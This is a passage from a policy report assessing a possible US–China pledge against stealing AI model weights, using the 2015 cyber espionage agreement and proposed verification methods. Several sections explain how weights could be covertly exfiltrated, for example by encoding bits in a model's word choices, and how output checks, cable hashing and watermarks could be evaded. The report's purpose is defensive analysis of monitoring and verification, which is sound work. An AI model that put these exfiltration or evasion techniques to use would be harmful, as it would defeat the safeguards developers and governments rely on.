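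Mussington wanted the two governments to agree on facts, definitions and a procedure for discussing disputes. Their computer emergency teams would exchange data directly. Investigators would look for changes in hackers' behaviour after the agreement, and in the servers and tools they were preparing for later attacks. Mussington thought this system could also protect relations between the two governments if someone discovered an old operation that the government behind it had not yet shut down. A pledge about model weights would need the same protection, because an intruder who broke in before the pledge might still have access years later.

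The words "knowingly support" caused another difficulty, because a government can benefit from a theft it didn't order. Chinese hackers include soldiers, spies, contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers. SWP (2025), a German research institute, finds that Chinese state programmes have sped up the growth of a domestic hacking industry. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese contractor that allegedly sometimes hacked targets on its own initiative and then tried to sell the data to security agencies. An agency that bought such data could deny having supported the theft.

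### The fall in detected intrusions

The best-known evidence of a change is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, the security company that owned Mandiant, reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted a compromise each time a group entered a victim's network from outside. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it found 262 compromises, 182 at American organisations and 80 elsewhere.

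FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. A Reuters story in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), described this as a 90% drop in two years. The monthly figures count intrusions in progress, so a single long intrusion is counted in many months. If each were counted only once, the 262 compromises over more than three years would average fewer than seven a month.

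Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye still saw 13 Chinese groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four semiconductor firms, though FireEye didn't see them take any data. At an American technology company, hackers collected files on navigation software, probably to copy them out of its network. Navigation technology has both military and commercial uses, so FireEye couldn't tell whether a theft like this served companies or the armed forces without knowing who received the data.

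Other evidence from the first two years was mixed. Less than a month after the pledge, the security company CrowdStrike said it had blocked Chinese intrusions into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies, starting the day after the announcement. In June 2016 an Obama administration official told Reuters that the government was not yet ready to say China was fully complying.

Chua (2017), a US Navy lieutenant, judged the agreement more favourably in a master's thesis, *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*. Chua compared FireEye's figures with Hackmageddon, a public record of cyberattacks, and scored attacks on qualities such as severity, directness and invasiveness, adapting a test that lawyers use to judge whether a cyberattack amounts to force. Chua concluded that China made a genuine effort to comply and that the agreement sped up a decline already under way. But Chua finished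 the thesis in December 2017, before most of the evidence against China appeared.

### The accusations of 2017 and 2018

In November 2017 the US Justice Department charged three Chinese nationals from the security company Boyusec with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. Prosecutors said the thefts from Trimble took place between December 2015 and March 2016, soon after the pledge. They alleged a commercial motive but did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the thefts, so the case did not prove that Beijing had broken its pledge.

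The US Trade Representative (USTR) went further in March 2018. It concluded that China conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks, and that this spying "persists and continues to evolve". The USTR was investigating whether to punish China with tariffs, so it had a reason to make the strongest case it could. The State Department was more guarded. Inside Cybersecurity quotes it as saying that the United States was "closely monitoring" China's adherence.

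In 2018, several well-informed observers still thought the agreement was working. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in July that "most people think it's holding", though he feared that the trade war would end it (Mitchell, 2018). *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018), published that summer by the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, described China's cyber activities as persistent. The Diplomat (2018) nevertheless read the report as implying that the agreement may have limited the kind of theft it targeted.

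In September 2018 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) published a study of the United States, Germany and Australia, each of which had an agreement of this kind with China. Its researchers used public sources and interviews with senior officials. According to The Strategist's summary, *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), they found that China was "clearly, or likely to be, in breach" of all three agreements.

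The evidence in that summary is uneven. For Germany, the summary cites an industry association's finding that cyber espionage affected 53% of companies and cost €55 billion a year, but these figures count spying by anyone, not only China. For Australia, it cites an attack on a university and intelligence reports that didn't name China. The American evidence is stronger because the USTR investigated China specifically.

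The American charges of late 2018 also differ as evidence about the pledge. In October, prosecutors accused officers of the Ministry of State Security's Jiangsu branch and several hackers of stealing designs for a jet engine, but the alleged hacking ended in May 2015, four months before the pledge. Soon after the October charges, prosecutors charged a state-owned Chinese chipmaker with stealing secrets from the American company Micron, allegedly through recruited employees, a method that a promise about hacking might not cover.

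The most damaging case for China came in December. Prosecutors accused two men of working with the ministry's Tianjin branch in a hacking campaign that continued into 2018. The hackers allegedly broke into companies that run other firms' computer systems, which gave them a way into those firms' networks. American and British officials said this violated China's commitments, and Beijing called the charges fabricated. If the allegations are true, a Chinese intelligence service was helping to steal commercial secrets well after Xi promised it would not.

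That November, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official and former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the previous year, according to Bloomberg. But South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* reports that he also said the number of attacks had fallen dramatically. Both statements can be true because the pledge banned the practice completely. A government that cut its thefts from a hundred to ten would have caused much less harm but still broken its promise.

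In an update the same month, the USTR found that Chinese hacking had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. This doesn't contradict Joyce either, because hacking could have increased during 2018 and still been well below its 2013 level.

### What counts of detected intrusions leave out

Counts of intrusions include only those that somebody detected. FireEye based its figures on its own customers and investigations, so they could miss thefts from companies that never hired it. It also acknowledged that it could see more in some regions than in others.

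Break-ins also take time to detect, so the most recent months look quieter than they were. The American national security blog emptywheel pointed out that FireEye's numbers might rise as companies called it in to investigate break-ins that had started months or years earlier.

Delays in discovering intrusions can make a constant rate of hacking look like a steep fall. Suppose hackers began 60 intrusions every month, and every six months victims discovered half of those still hidden. An investigator counting in June 2016 would know of about 57 intrusions that began in April 2014, 52 that began in January 2015 and only 7 that began in May 2016.

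In the example, though, delay hardly affects the count for early 2015. The Cipher Brief puts the actual number of active operations at more than 60 in 2013 and just over 30 by early 2015. A fall that large and that early was probably real. The later fall, from around two dozen at the time of the agreement to a handful, is less certain, and it is the part the agreement could most plausibly have caused.

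More skilled hackers would further distort the count of detected intrusions. Suppose one group carries out 100 intrusions and victims notice 60% of them. A more skilled group then takes over and carries out 50, of which victims notice 10%. Detected intrusions fall from 60 to 5, or by 92%, although actual intrusions have only halved.

Segal, in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, argues that the right measure is the effect on American economic interests. Even a perfect count could miss this, because one theft of a valuable engine design could cost more than fifty thefts of routine documents. Segal's measure is right in principle but much harder to apply, since victims may not know what they lost or whether a competitor used it.

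### Why the hacking fell

At least four explanations for the fall have some support, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of sanctions and prosecution | A fall after the 2014 charges and again before Xi's visit, mainly in the United States; a return if the threat loses its force | Both falls occurred, and hacking later returned, but FireEye also saw fewer intrusions in other countries |
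| Anti-corruption drive and military reform | A fall in many countries at once, whatever the state of diplomacy | The anti-corruption drive came early enough; the main military reform did not |
| Transfer of work to the Ministry of State Security | A dip, then fewer but more skilled intrusions by the ministry's hackers | Later charges and targeting fit, but some of the ministry's hackers were already at work by 2010 |
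| Better concealment | Detected intrusions fall faster than real ones, and investigators later find old break-ins | Investigators later found campaigns that had continued through the quiet period |

The explanations overlap. A government afraid of sanctions could respond by giving the work to spies who were less likely to get caught.

FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge and before anyone had negotiated it, so the pledge can't have started the decline. If Chinese operations fell from about 60 to 24 before the agreement and then to about 5, roughly two-thirds of the fall came before the agreement. The Cipher Brief therefore concludes that the agreement locked in an existing trend.

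American pressure could have caused the decline in Chinese hacking of US targets. The United States charged five PLA officers in May 2014, just before the decline began. FireEye saw another drop shortly before Xi's visit, when the threat of sanctions was greatest, though it suspected that Beijing might only have wanted to avoid embarrassment during the trip. Segal and Laskai say that Chinese hacking increased in other countries in 2015, particularly in Southeast Asia. If China had only been reorganising its hackers, it would have had less reason to reduce its attacks on the United States in particular.

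Changes inside China probably also helped. Segal, who wrote the American part of ASPI's study, explains that many military hackers had been stealing for private profit after work, using equipment they had set up on duty. Xi's campaign against corruption, which began soon after he took power in late 2012, made this dangerous. The PLA's reorganisation is a weaker explanation for the initial fall, because Xi moved its cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force only at the end of December 2015, when most of the decline was over. The reorganisation may help explain why the military units didn't return to commercial theft.

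The transfer to the Ministry of State Security fits the later evidence best. The ministry had more skilled hackers, and most of the important American charges in 2018 concerned its regional branches. MERICS (2023), a German institute that studies China, also describes a shift from mass phishing emails to long-term attacks on chosen targets. But the Jiangsu case suggests that the ministry was stealing commercial secrets years before the supposed transfer. The main change may have been that the military hackers, who were easier to detect, dropped out.

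Segal and Laskai offer two readings of China's intentions. China may always have meant to keep stealing and only wanted to avoid getting caught. Or it may have kept its promise while relations were good and broken it when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. The jet engine and Tianjin cases support the first reading for the ministry's hackers, while Joyce's remark that China's behaviour had worsened over the previous year fits the second. FireEye found no coordinated change across the groups it tracked, so different parts of the Chinese state may well have had different intentions.

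Prosecutions, the threat of sanctions and Xi's discipline campaign probably caused most of the real reduction in Chinese hacking. The pledge was still a modest success, given that it had no enforcement. It probably helped keep military hackers away from American companies for a couple of years, though it seems to have restrained them more than the intelligence services. It also gave other governments a standard to cite. China made similar promises to Britain, Australia and Canada, and Carnegie Endowment (2021) credits the agreement with preparing the way for the G20 statement.

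### How the pledge looks a decade later

Recent assessments are mostly pessimistic. T20 (2023), a network of think tanks that advises the G20, reported that state-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial gain quadrupled between 2015 and 2022. This is compatible with the 90% drop FireEye reported, because FireEye tracked suspected Chinese groups through its own customers until mid-2016, while T20's figure covers state-sponsored operations in general over a much longer period. The increase suggests that the wider norm failed, but it does not show how well China kept its promise to the United States.

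Some researchers have shifted their attention from the promise not to steal commercial secrets to how countries can defend against such theft. ASPI's *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* (2025) examines how well 11 emerging economies, including India, Brazil and Vietnam, could resist it. The report finds that they have laws on the subject but little ability to enforce them. The Strategist, ASPI's online magazine, describes a shift in targets towards emerging economies, which are in a weak position to threaten China with sanctions.

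In notes to a 2025 podcast about the agreement, the security company Rubrik credits Obama's combination of diplomacy, the agreement itself and the threat of sanctions with results "even against a formidable adversary like China". That is a fair description of 2015, but less so of later years.

Neither government seems to have formally withdrawn the pledge, and neither emphasized it much at the 2026 summit. The twice-yearly ministerial talks lasted only until the end of the Obama administration. A successor dialogue met in October 2017, then lapsed as relations worsened. The dialogue and incident channel that the two presidents agreed to in September 2026 resemble the talks and hotline of 2015. But the 2015 talks accompanied a specific promise, while the new dialogue exists to "exchange views on risks and benefits", in the wording ChinaTechNews quotes.

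### A promise that cost Washington little

The United States had already disavowed spying to help its own companies, so the 2015 agreement required no change in its official policy. China had always denied hacking companies, so it could promise not to do so without the embarrassment of admitting that it had. The Chinese agencies responsible for the theft did have to give it up, but both governments could present the agreement as affirming what they already believed.

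A pledge not to steal weights for commercial purposes would be as easy to sign as the 2015 agreement, but a ban on taking them for any purpose would be harder because it would restrict American as well as Chinese intelligence.

Chinese officials might take a promise more seriously if the NSA had to give something up too. But American negotiators would need to persuade their own intelligence agencies to agree, which they hardly had to do in 2015.

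### Too few thefts to count

Chinese hackers broke into so many companies before 2015 that outsiders could see a trend. Even if investigators missed most intrusions, a fall from dozens to a handful was still informative. Outsiders can't see a similar trend in weight theft because only a few companies hold frontier weights, there is no publicly confirmed theft, and a thief may need only one or two copies a year.

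If a rival steals a model every two years and the victim discovers 40% of thefts, the victim has a 36% chance of discovering none in four years. Suppose officials initially think the rival is equally likely to be stealing at this rate or keeping its promise. After four years without a detected theft, their confidence that it is keeping its promise should rise from 50% to only about 74%, and by then the models would be long out of date.

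The two governments could instead count break-ins at AI developers, because these are likely to be much more common than thefts of weights. But a pledge that protected only weights would still permit other spying on developers, so a high number of break-ins would not show whether either side had broken the pledge. To make the count useful, they would have to ban all intrusions into frontier developers, which would end the monitoring that supporters of deterrence by sabotage want to preserve.

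### When the threat of sanctions works

The threat was credible in 2015 because the legal order was ready, American officials had named their targets in broad terms, and Xi had a state visit to protect. China could also expect to escape punishment by agreeing. Segal and Laskai suggest that this expectation had disappeared by 2018. With tariffs and investment restrictions already in place, Chinese leaders might have thought they had little left to gain from keeping the promise.

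The same problem is worse for AI. Washington already restricts chip exports to China, and Beijing may reasonably doubt that the restrictions would be lifted if it refrained from stealing weights. Threatening more restrictions would still put some pressure on Beijing, but less than in 2015, and China could now retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. The United States might have more success if it offered something in return for restraint, such as relaxing particular controls, though American supporters of those controls would object.

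Sanctions also work best against companies that use stolen secrets in products they sell abroad, whereas an intelligence service can run a stolen model in its own data centre without selling anything. The victim could punish other Chinese companies, but it would first need good evidence that Chinese intelligence had taken the weights. If the chance of obtaining that evidence is 20%, a penalty that costs China $10 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion. Leaders who thought the model might help decide who dominates AI would consider $2 billion a low price.

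### One theft may be enough

A 90% fall in thefts of ordinary trade secrets is a large improvement, because an aerospace company that loses one design instead of ten still has nine that its competitors lack. But if one attempt to steal the weights of a developer's best model succeeds, the developer has lost the whole model, however many other attempts it stopped.

Suppose a rival makes ten attempts a year on a developer's weights, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If a pledge stopped nine of the ten and left the tenth unchanged, the chance would fall to 20%. But Chinese hacking after 2015 seems to have become less common but more skilled. If the one remaining attempt had a 60% chance of success, the yearly risk would fall only to 60%.

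A pledge that worked as well as the 2015 agreement could therefore reduce the risk to weights without making them safe. It would help developers with good security most, because their defences could stop or at least detect the remaining attempts. It would also have to bind every agency that might make an attempt. China's Ministry of State Security took part in the 2015 talks, but according to American prosecutors its hackers continued stealing after the agreement.

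## Whether weight security can be checked without exposing it

The 2015 agreement had no means of verification, so each government had to judge the other's conduct by what its own spies and security companies happened to notice. Under a joint commitment on model weights, each state would want to know whether the other was protecting the weights in its own country and whether it had stolen any. Protection depends on equipment and routines in known buildings, which an inspector could at least visit, but a stolen copy could be stored anywhere.

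### What an inspection gives away

Arms control agreements are rare, even though rivals could save a great deal of money by limiting their weapons together. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this partly to what inspections reveal. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could prove its good faith by allowing inspections, but they would reveal too much. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack it.

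In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement, which they call the security requirement. If no level of monitoring meets both, the states reach no agreement.

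This could also happen with weights. To use invented numbers, suppose a state wants at least a 60% chance of catching missing protections, and its rival will accept inspections only if they add no more than 5 percentage points to its yearly risk of theft. A brief visit might have a 30% chance of catching missing protections and add 1 point to the risk, while a thorough inspection might have a 90% chance and add 15 points. The brief visit would miss too much and the thorough inspection would add too much risk, but a method with a 70% chance that added 3 points would be acceptable to both states.

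Weight security is hard to inspect safely because inspectors have to examine the defences themselves. The risk is greater when those defences are weak. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, or "the bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it. If most frontier developers are still short of a solid SL3, a rival would learn from a thorough inspection today which of them to attack and how. Inspections would be safer once developers had defences that worked even against an attacker who knew about them.

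In another respect, weight security is easier to check than arms. Coe and Vaynman find that monitoring has to be better when a cheater has more to gain. A government would gain little by skipping the basic protections, so only the more expensive protections at SL4 would need close checking.

In a later book, Vaynman argues that when political uncertainty leads adversaries to an agreement, those that had relied on informal understandings choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception choose intensive monitoring. Washington and Beijing can each expect the other to guard its own weights out of self-interest, so light monitoring may be enough for that part of a commitment. Neither would as readily expect the other to stop stealing weights.

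### Four ways to check protections

| Method | What a rival would learn | What could leak | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard with domestic audits | Whether the other state's own auditors think its developers comply | Very little, if the auditors share only their verdict | Standards exist, but methods for auditing AI security are immature |
| Trusted third-party inspector | Whether an outsider thinks the protections are in place | The defences' layout and weak points, if spies infiltrate the inspectorate | Familiar from nuclear inspections, but untried for weights |
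| Hardware that holds the weights | Whether a genuine, correctly configured device holds them | Little, unless the maker has hidden a flaw in the device | Partial versions are on sale; the full device is several years away |
| Limits on data leaving a facility | Whether undeclared data is leaving through the monitored cables | The amount and timing of traffic | Simple caps are possible now; monitoring that rivals could both trust is only a design |

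The European Union already has a domestic standard of sorts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect them from theft. An accompanying code of practice calls for measures such as encryption, protection against insiders, independent testing and simulated attacks. The United States and China could each adopt a similar standard and publish only whether their developers had met it.

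Gekker and colleagues warn that regulators still lack practical ways to verify that companies follow such standards, and that companies may learn to satisfy auditors without becoming more secure. Commercial testers can imitate criminal gangs and some capable state agencies, but none can fully imitate a leading state's best effort. A certificate could therefore be good evidence of security at SL3 and perhaps at SL4, but not at SL5. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments run their own tests, using what their intelligence services know about real attackers.

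A rival would still have to believe the result. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Employees could help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mostly covers how to verify what AI chips are doing and largely leaves aside companies' general cybersecurity. But it notes that whistleblowers would be well placed to reveal whether most staff follow security practices that plainly affect their daily work. If a standard forbids staff to keep weights on laptops, for example, hundreds of people will know whether the company enforces it, since OpenAI's GPT-4 paper alone lists 287 contributors.

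Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and verifiers, limited to questions that both sides have agreed on. Both governments would have to make such conversations legal. Today, a Chinese engineer who described a laboratory's security to a foreigner might well break the counter-espionage law, and an American engineer would at least risk being fired.

### Inspectors from outside

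A third party could have full access and report only whether a state was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off between transparency and security, but both states would have to trust the inspectors to be impartial and to keep the other side's spies out.

Iraq had good reason to obstruct United Nations weapons inspectors after the Gulf War of 1991. The inspectors, from a commission called UNSCOM, were looking for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup against Saddam Hussein. The inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces and to the office that hid the weapons programmes, but that office also handled his personal security. Iraq obstructed them mainly at such places. American officials took this as evidence that Iraq had weapons to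 hide, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. A state that kept inspectors out of its weight stores might likewise be hiding only how its defences work.

Negotiators can reduce the risk by restricting what inspectors can see. In the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" for a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty relied on more limited inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which lets states photograph each other's territory from the air, the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own, as Bucknall and colleagues recount.

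An inspector of weight security could use equipment the host had examined and give only yes-or-no answers to an agreed list of questions. Even a "no" would reveal a weakness to the rival, so the inspector should probably report failures to the host first and allow time for repairs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that monitoring them exposes fewer unrelated secrets.

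### Hardware that vouches for itself

A device could also report on its own security. In confidential computing, a processor works on data inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't read. The processor can also produce an attestation, a cryptographic proof of what code it is running, which others can check remotely. Cloud companies already sell such systems. But Gekker and colleagues point out that even the best systems depend on dozens of components, and that an attacker who compromises any one may be able to read the weights. The industry also lacks a common standard for attestation.

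A more radical proposal is a secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions that a thief could use to copy files. The chip would keep the weights in write-once memory, and fixed circuits would prevent them from reaching the part that handles questions and answers. The device would detect any attempt to open the enclosure and erase its secrets. Before loading any weights, the developer or an outside party could use attestation to confirm that the module was genuine and correctly configured.

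Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. They cite estimates that developing enclosures that could resist a leading state might by itself take 18 months to 4 years. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%.

Gekker and colleagues mention international verification as a possible use for the module, which could prove that it was working without revealing how the rest of the building was protected. But a developer trains a model on ordinary chips before loading it into the module, and attestation can't prove that no other copy exists. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes special hardware that could confirm that a training run had followed agreed rules, but acknowledges a similar limit, that the hardware reveals nothing about data centres without it.

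Rivals would also have to agree on who makes the device. Beijing would hardly trust its best models to an American device whose maker held the keys, and Washington wouldn't accept a Chinese one. Each state could build its own, but then each would have to trust the attestation of a device its rival had made.

### Watching what leaves the building

The simplest check is to measure how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. If a weight store can send no more than a megabyte a second, a rival could in principle confirm this with a meter without learning anything about the store's other defences. But a cap that tight doesn't suit the servers that answer customers' questions, because they hold the weights and must also send out a lot of text. A thief who controls such a server can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, for example by choosing between two equally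 natural words to encode a 0 or a 1.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect weights being smuggled out in a model's responses. A separate, well-protected computer reruns the model and looks for words it was unlikely to have chosen. Models choose words partly at random, but a rerun with the same random seed should produce nearly the same choices. Because of small rounding differences between runs, the checker has to tolerate some mismatches, and a thief can still hide data in those. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information a thief could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it. In one example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

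This would help a developer protect itself, but a rival would also need evidence that the check was running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could provide it. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would compute hashes of the data passing through, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The rival would receive only the hashes. Later it could pick some at random and require the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility, where computers would check that it matched the declared work. With 3,200 challenges, the rival would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who had misreported one record in a thousand.

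Optical splitters would give each side a copy of the signals, so the owner could confirm that only hashes were going out and the rival could confirm that the hashes were correct. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had built, which is an advantage when states suspect each other of tampering with chips.

Cankaya and colleagues intended their system to catch owners who secretly ran forbidden work. They haven't built it yet, but they think a demonstration would take a few engineers a few months. They calculate that if a cluster of 200,000 chips ran at full capacity and a dishonest operator controlled every answer, the operator could still use the leftover randomness to smuggle out about 40 megabits a second, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Rinberg and colleagues' estimate of 200 days assumes far less traffic. The check is therefore much more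 useful for a model that a developer keeps for its own research than for one that serves millions of customers.

That gap may narrow. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a large model's calculations exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. If every run gave the same result, the checker would not have to tolerate mismatches. But devices on the cables would not catch an employee who carried out a hard drive, so the building would still need guards.

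### Why theft is harder to check than protection

To check that a rival has not stolen weights, inspectors would have to show that it has no copy of them. Some scholars think that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman disagree, because the United Nations could in principle have put inspectors in every possible site at much less cost than a war. Inspectors couldn't cover every place where weights might be hidden, because a terabyte fits on a drive that an officer can carry in a pocket, and no state would let foreigners search its intelligence headquarters.

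Running a stolen model takes chips, which are harder to hide than its weights but may still escape detection. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on a single analysis suggesting that outsiders could detect a secret facility with the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It doesn't establish how small a facility would have to be to escape notice. Baker and colleagues' methods are for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A spy service that only wanted to study a stolen model could use far fewer chips, in a building that already had computers for other work.

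A state that discovers a theft may be unable to reveal how it found out. Suppose an American agent in a Chinese ministry sees officials using a stolen model. If Washington accuses Beijing and produces the evidence, it may lose the agent and its best chance of detecting the next theft. If it withholds the evidence, few other governments will support a punishment. Coe and Vaynman call this a disclosure dilemma. Washington could give the evidence to a neutral body in confidence, but only if it trusted that body to keep Chinese intelligence out.

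### What fingerprints and watermarks can establish

If the thief lets others use the stolen model, its original developer may be able to recognise it. Comparing the two models' weights would give the best evidence. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) computes a fingerprint from mathematical properties of the weights. In the paper's tests, the fingerprint survived common alterations such as compression and further training. But the developer needs the suspect model's weights, which it would normally have only if the thief had published them or a court had seized them.

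Other methods need only the suspect model's answers. A developer can train its model to give a secret reply to a secret question, then put that question to the suspect model. *Stemma* (2026) instead compares how two models respond to carefully chosen inputs, but it assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test. A competent intelligence service would probably adapt the model, and even more likely would never let outsiders query it.

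Watermarks in text could work without any access to the suspect. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a well-known scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before choosing each token, the system uses the previous one to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list", then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens in a text and calculate

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

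where T is the number of tokens, G is how many of them are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In a text of 400 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance alone would make about 200 green. If 240 are green, z is 40 divided by 10, or 4. An unmarked text would score that high only about once in 30,000 times.

This scheme wouldn't catch a weight thief, who could run the model with software that doesn't add the watermark. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that text watermarks are not enough to establish which model someone has copied. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tries to solve the problem by building the watermark into the weights, so that the developer can test any suspect text. The method assumes that the thief has neither the secret key nor the original, unmarked weights, but a thief who broke into the developer's main weight store might have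 both.

*WoE Wrote It?* also aims to detect text from models distilled from the stolen one. That would help a company protect its property, but could confuse a dispute between governments. If text from a Chinese model carried an American watermark, Washington might not be able to tell whether China had stolen the weights, which would break a pledge about them, or a Chinese company had trained its model on millions of purchased answers, which would not.

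False matches are another danger. Zhang and colleagues warn that many existing fingerprints produce them or allow people to make false claims of ownership. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the usual tests lack rigorous statistical guarantees, which makes them less reliable for high-stakes use. A test with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly match about two of every 200 unrelated models. A third country could also forge some watermarks by studying a model's answers, making it look as if one rival had stolen the other's weights.

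Even a perfect match would prove only that one model came from another. It wouldn't show who took the weights, or whether a company got them from its government, a criminal gang or a disloyal employee. Fingerprints would help enforce a ban on accepting or passing on stolen weights, at least when companies used the weights openly, but they would do little to stop a spy service that kept its copy to itself.

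### Spying as a way to check agreements

The victim may never see the stolen model, so the best chance of discovering a theft may be to spy on the thief. States have often relied on their own intelligence to check agreements. The Washington and London naval treaties between the world wars limited large warships but did not provide for inspections, because each navy expected its spies and the newspapers to notice a battleship under construction. The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first agreement on strategic missiles, SALT I, after satellites had become good enough to count the launchers.

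Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among six ways to verify AI agreements. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from governments rather than through its own inspections. If the United States and China promised to stop all spying on each other's AI, each would lose one of its few ways to check whether the other had kept the promise. A total ban might therefore be less stable than a partial one.

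This is a good argument against a ban on all espionage, but a weaker one against a ban on breaking into AI developers. An American agency looking for stolen weights would want to watch Chinese intelligence, which might have taken them, at least as much as DeepSeek or Alibaba. The narrower ban would still let the agency watch Chinese intelligence. The agency would lose track of a stolen model only when Chinese intelligence passed the weights to a company.

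Weights are also harder for intelligence agencies to track than warships. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, but a thief can copy a file in days and keep the copy in a drawer. Intelligence agencies can also mislead their own governments. American analysts concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still developing banned weapons, despite little direct evidence, because they knew Iraq was good at hiding things. An agency that expects its rival to steal weights could likewise treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the theft was well hidden.

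### Watching without copying

A narrower rule would let spies observe a rival's developers but forbid them to copy weights. It would preserve much of the access that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction requires, but a developer that discovered an intruder might not be able to tell whether the intruder was there to observe or to steal weights.

Intruders who want to observe a lab and those who want to steal its weights may break in by the same methods, but they become easier to tell apart once they start taking data. If outgoing data were capped at one megabyte a second, removing a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days, while removing a gigabyte of messages would take about 17 minutes.

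The speed of the theft also matters. Rinberg and colleagues consider a case in which 10,000 servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights, too quickly for the developer to react even if it recognised the theft. If the theft takes days or weeks, the developer's security staff have a reasonable chance of noticing and stopping it. A theft spread over many months could pass for ordinary traffic or patient observation, although the model might be out of date before the thief had all of it.

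Negotiators could avoid some of this uncertainty by forbidding any intrusion into certain systems, whatever the intruder did there. A developer that kept its weights in a separate store could then treat any foreign intrusion there as a breach of the rule, without having to prove what the intruder wanted. The rule would also have to cover the servers that run the model for customers, since they hold the weights too. It would do little to protect a developer that left copies of its weights all over its network.

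Each side would still expel every intruder it found, and would agree only that an intruder who had stayed away from the weights had not broken the pledge. In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites that each used to check the agreement. A similar promise about hackers would be reckless, because a satellite can only watch, while a hacker who is reading messages may later copy weights or sabotage a training run.

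Governments could also give each other fewer reasons to break in. If Cankaya and colleagues' devices worked, for instance, a state could learn a good deal about a rival's use of a data centre without hacking it. The more a state could learn by agreed means, the less likely it would seem that any intruder it sent was only there to observe.
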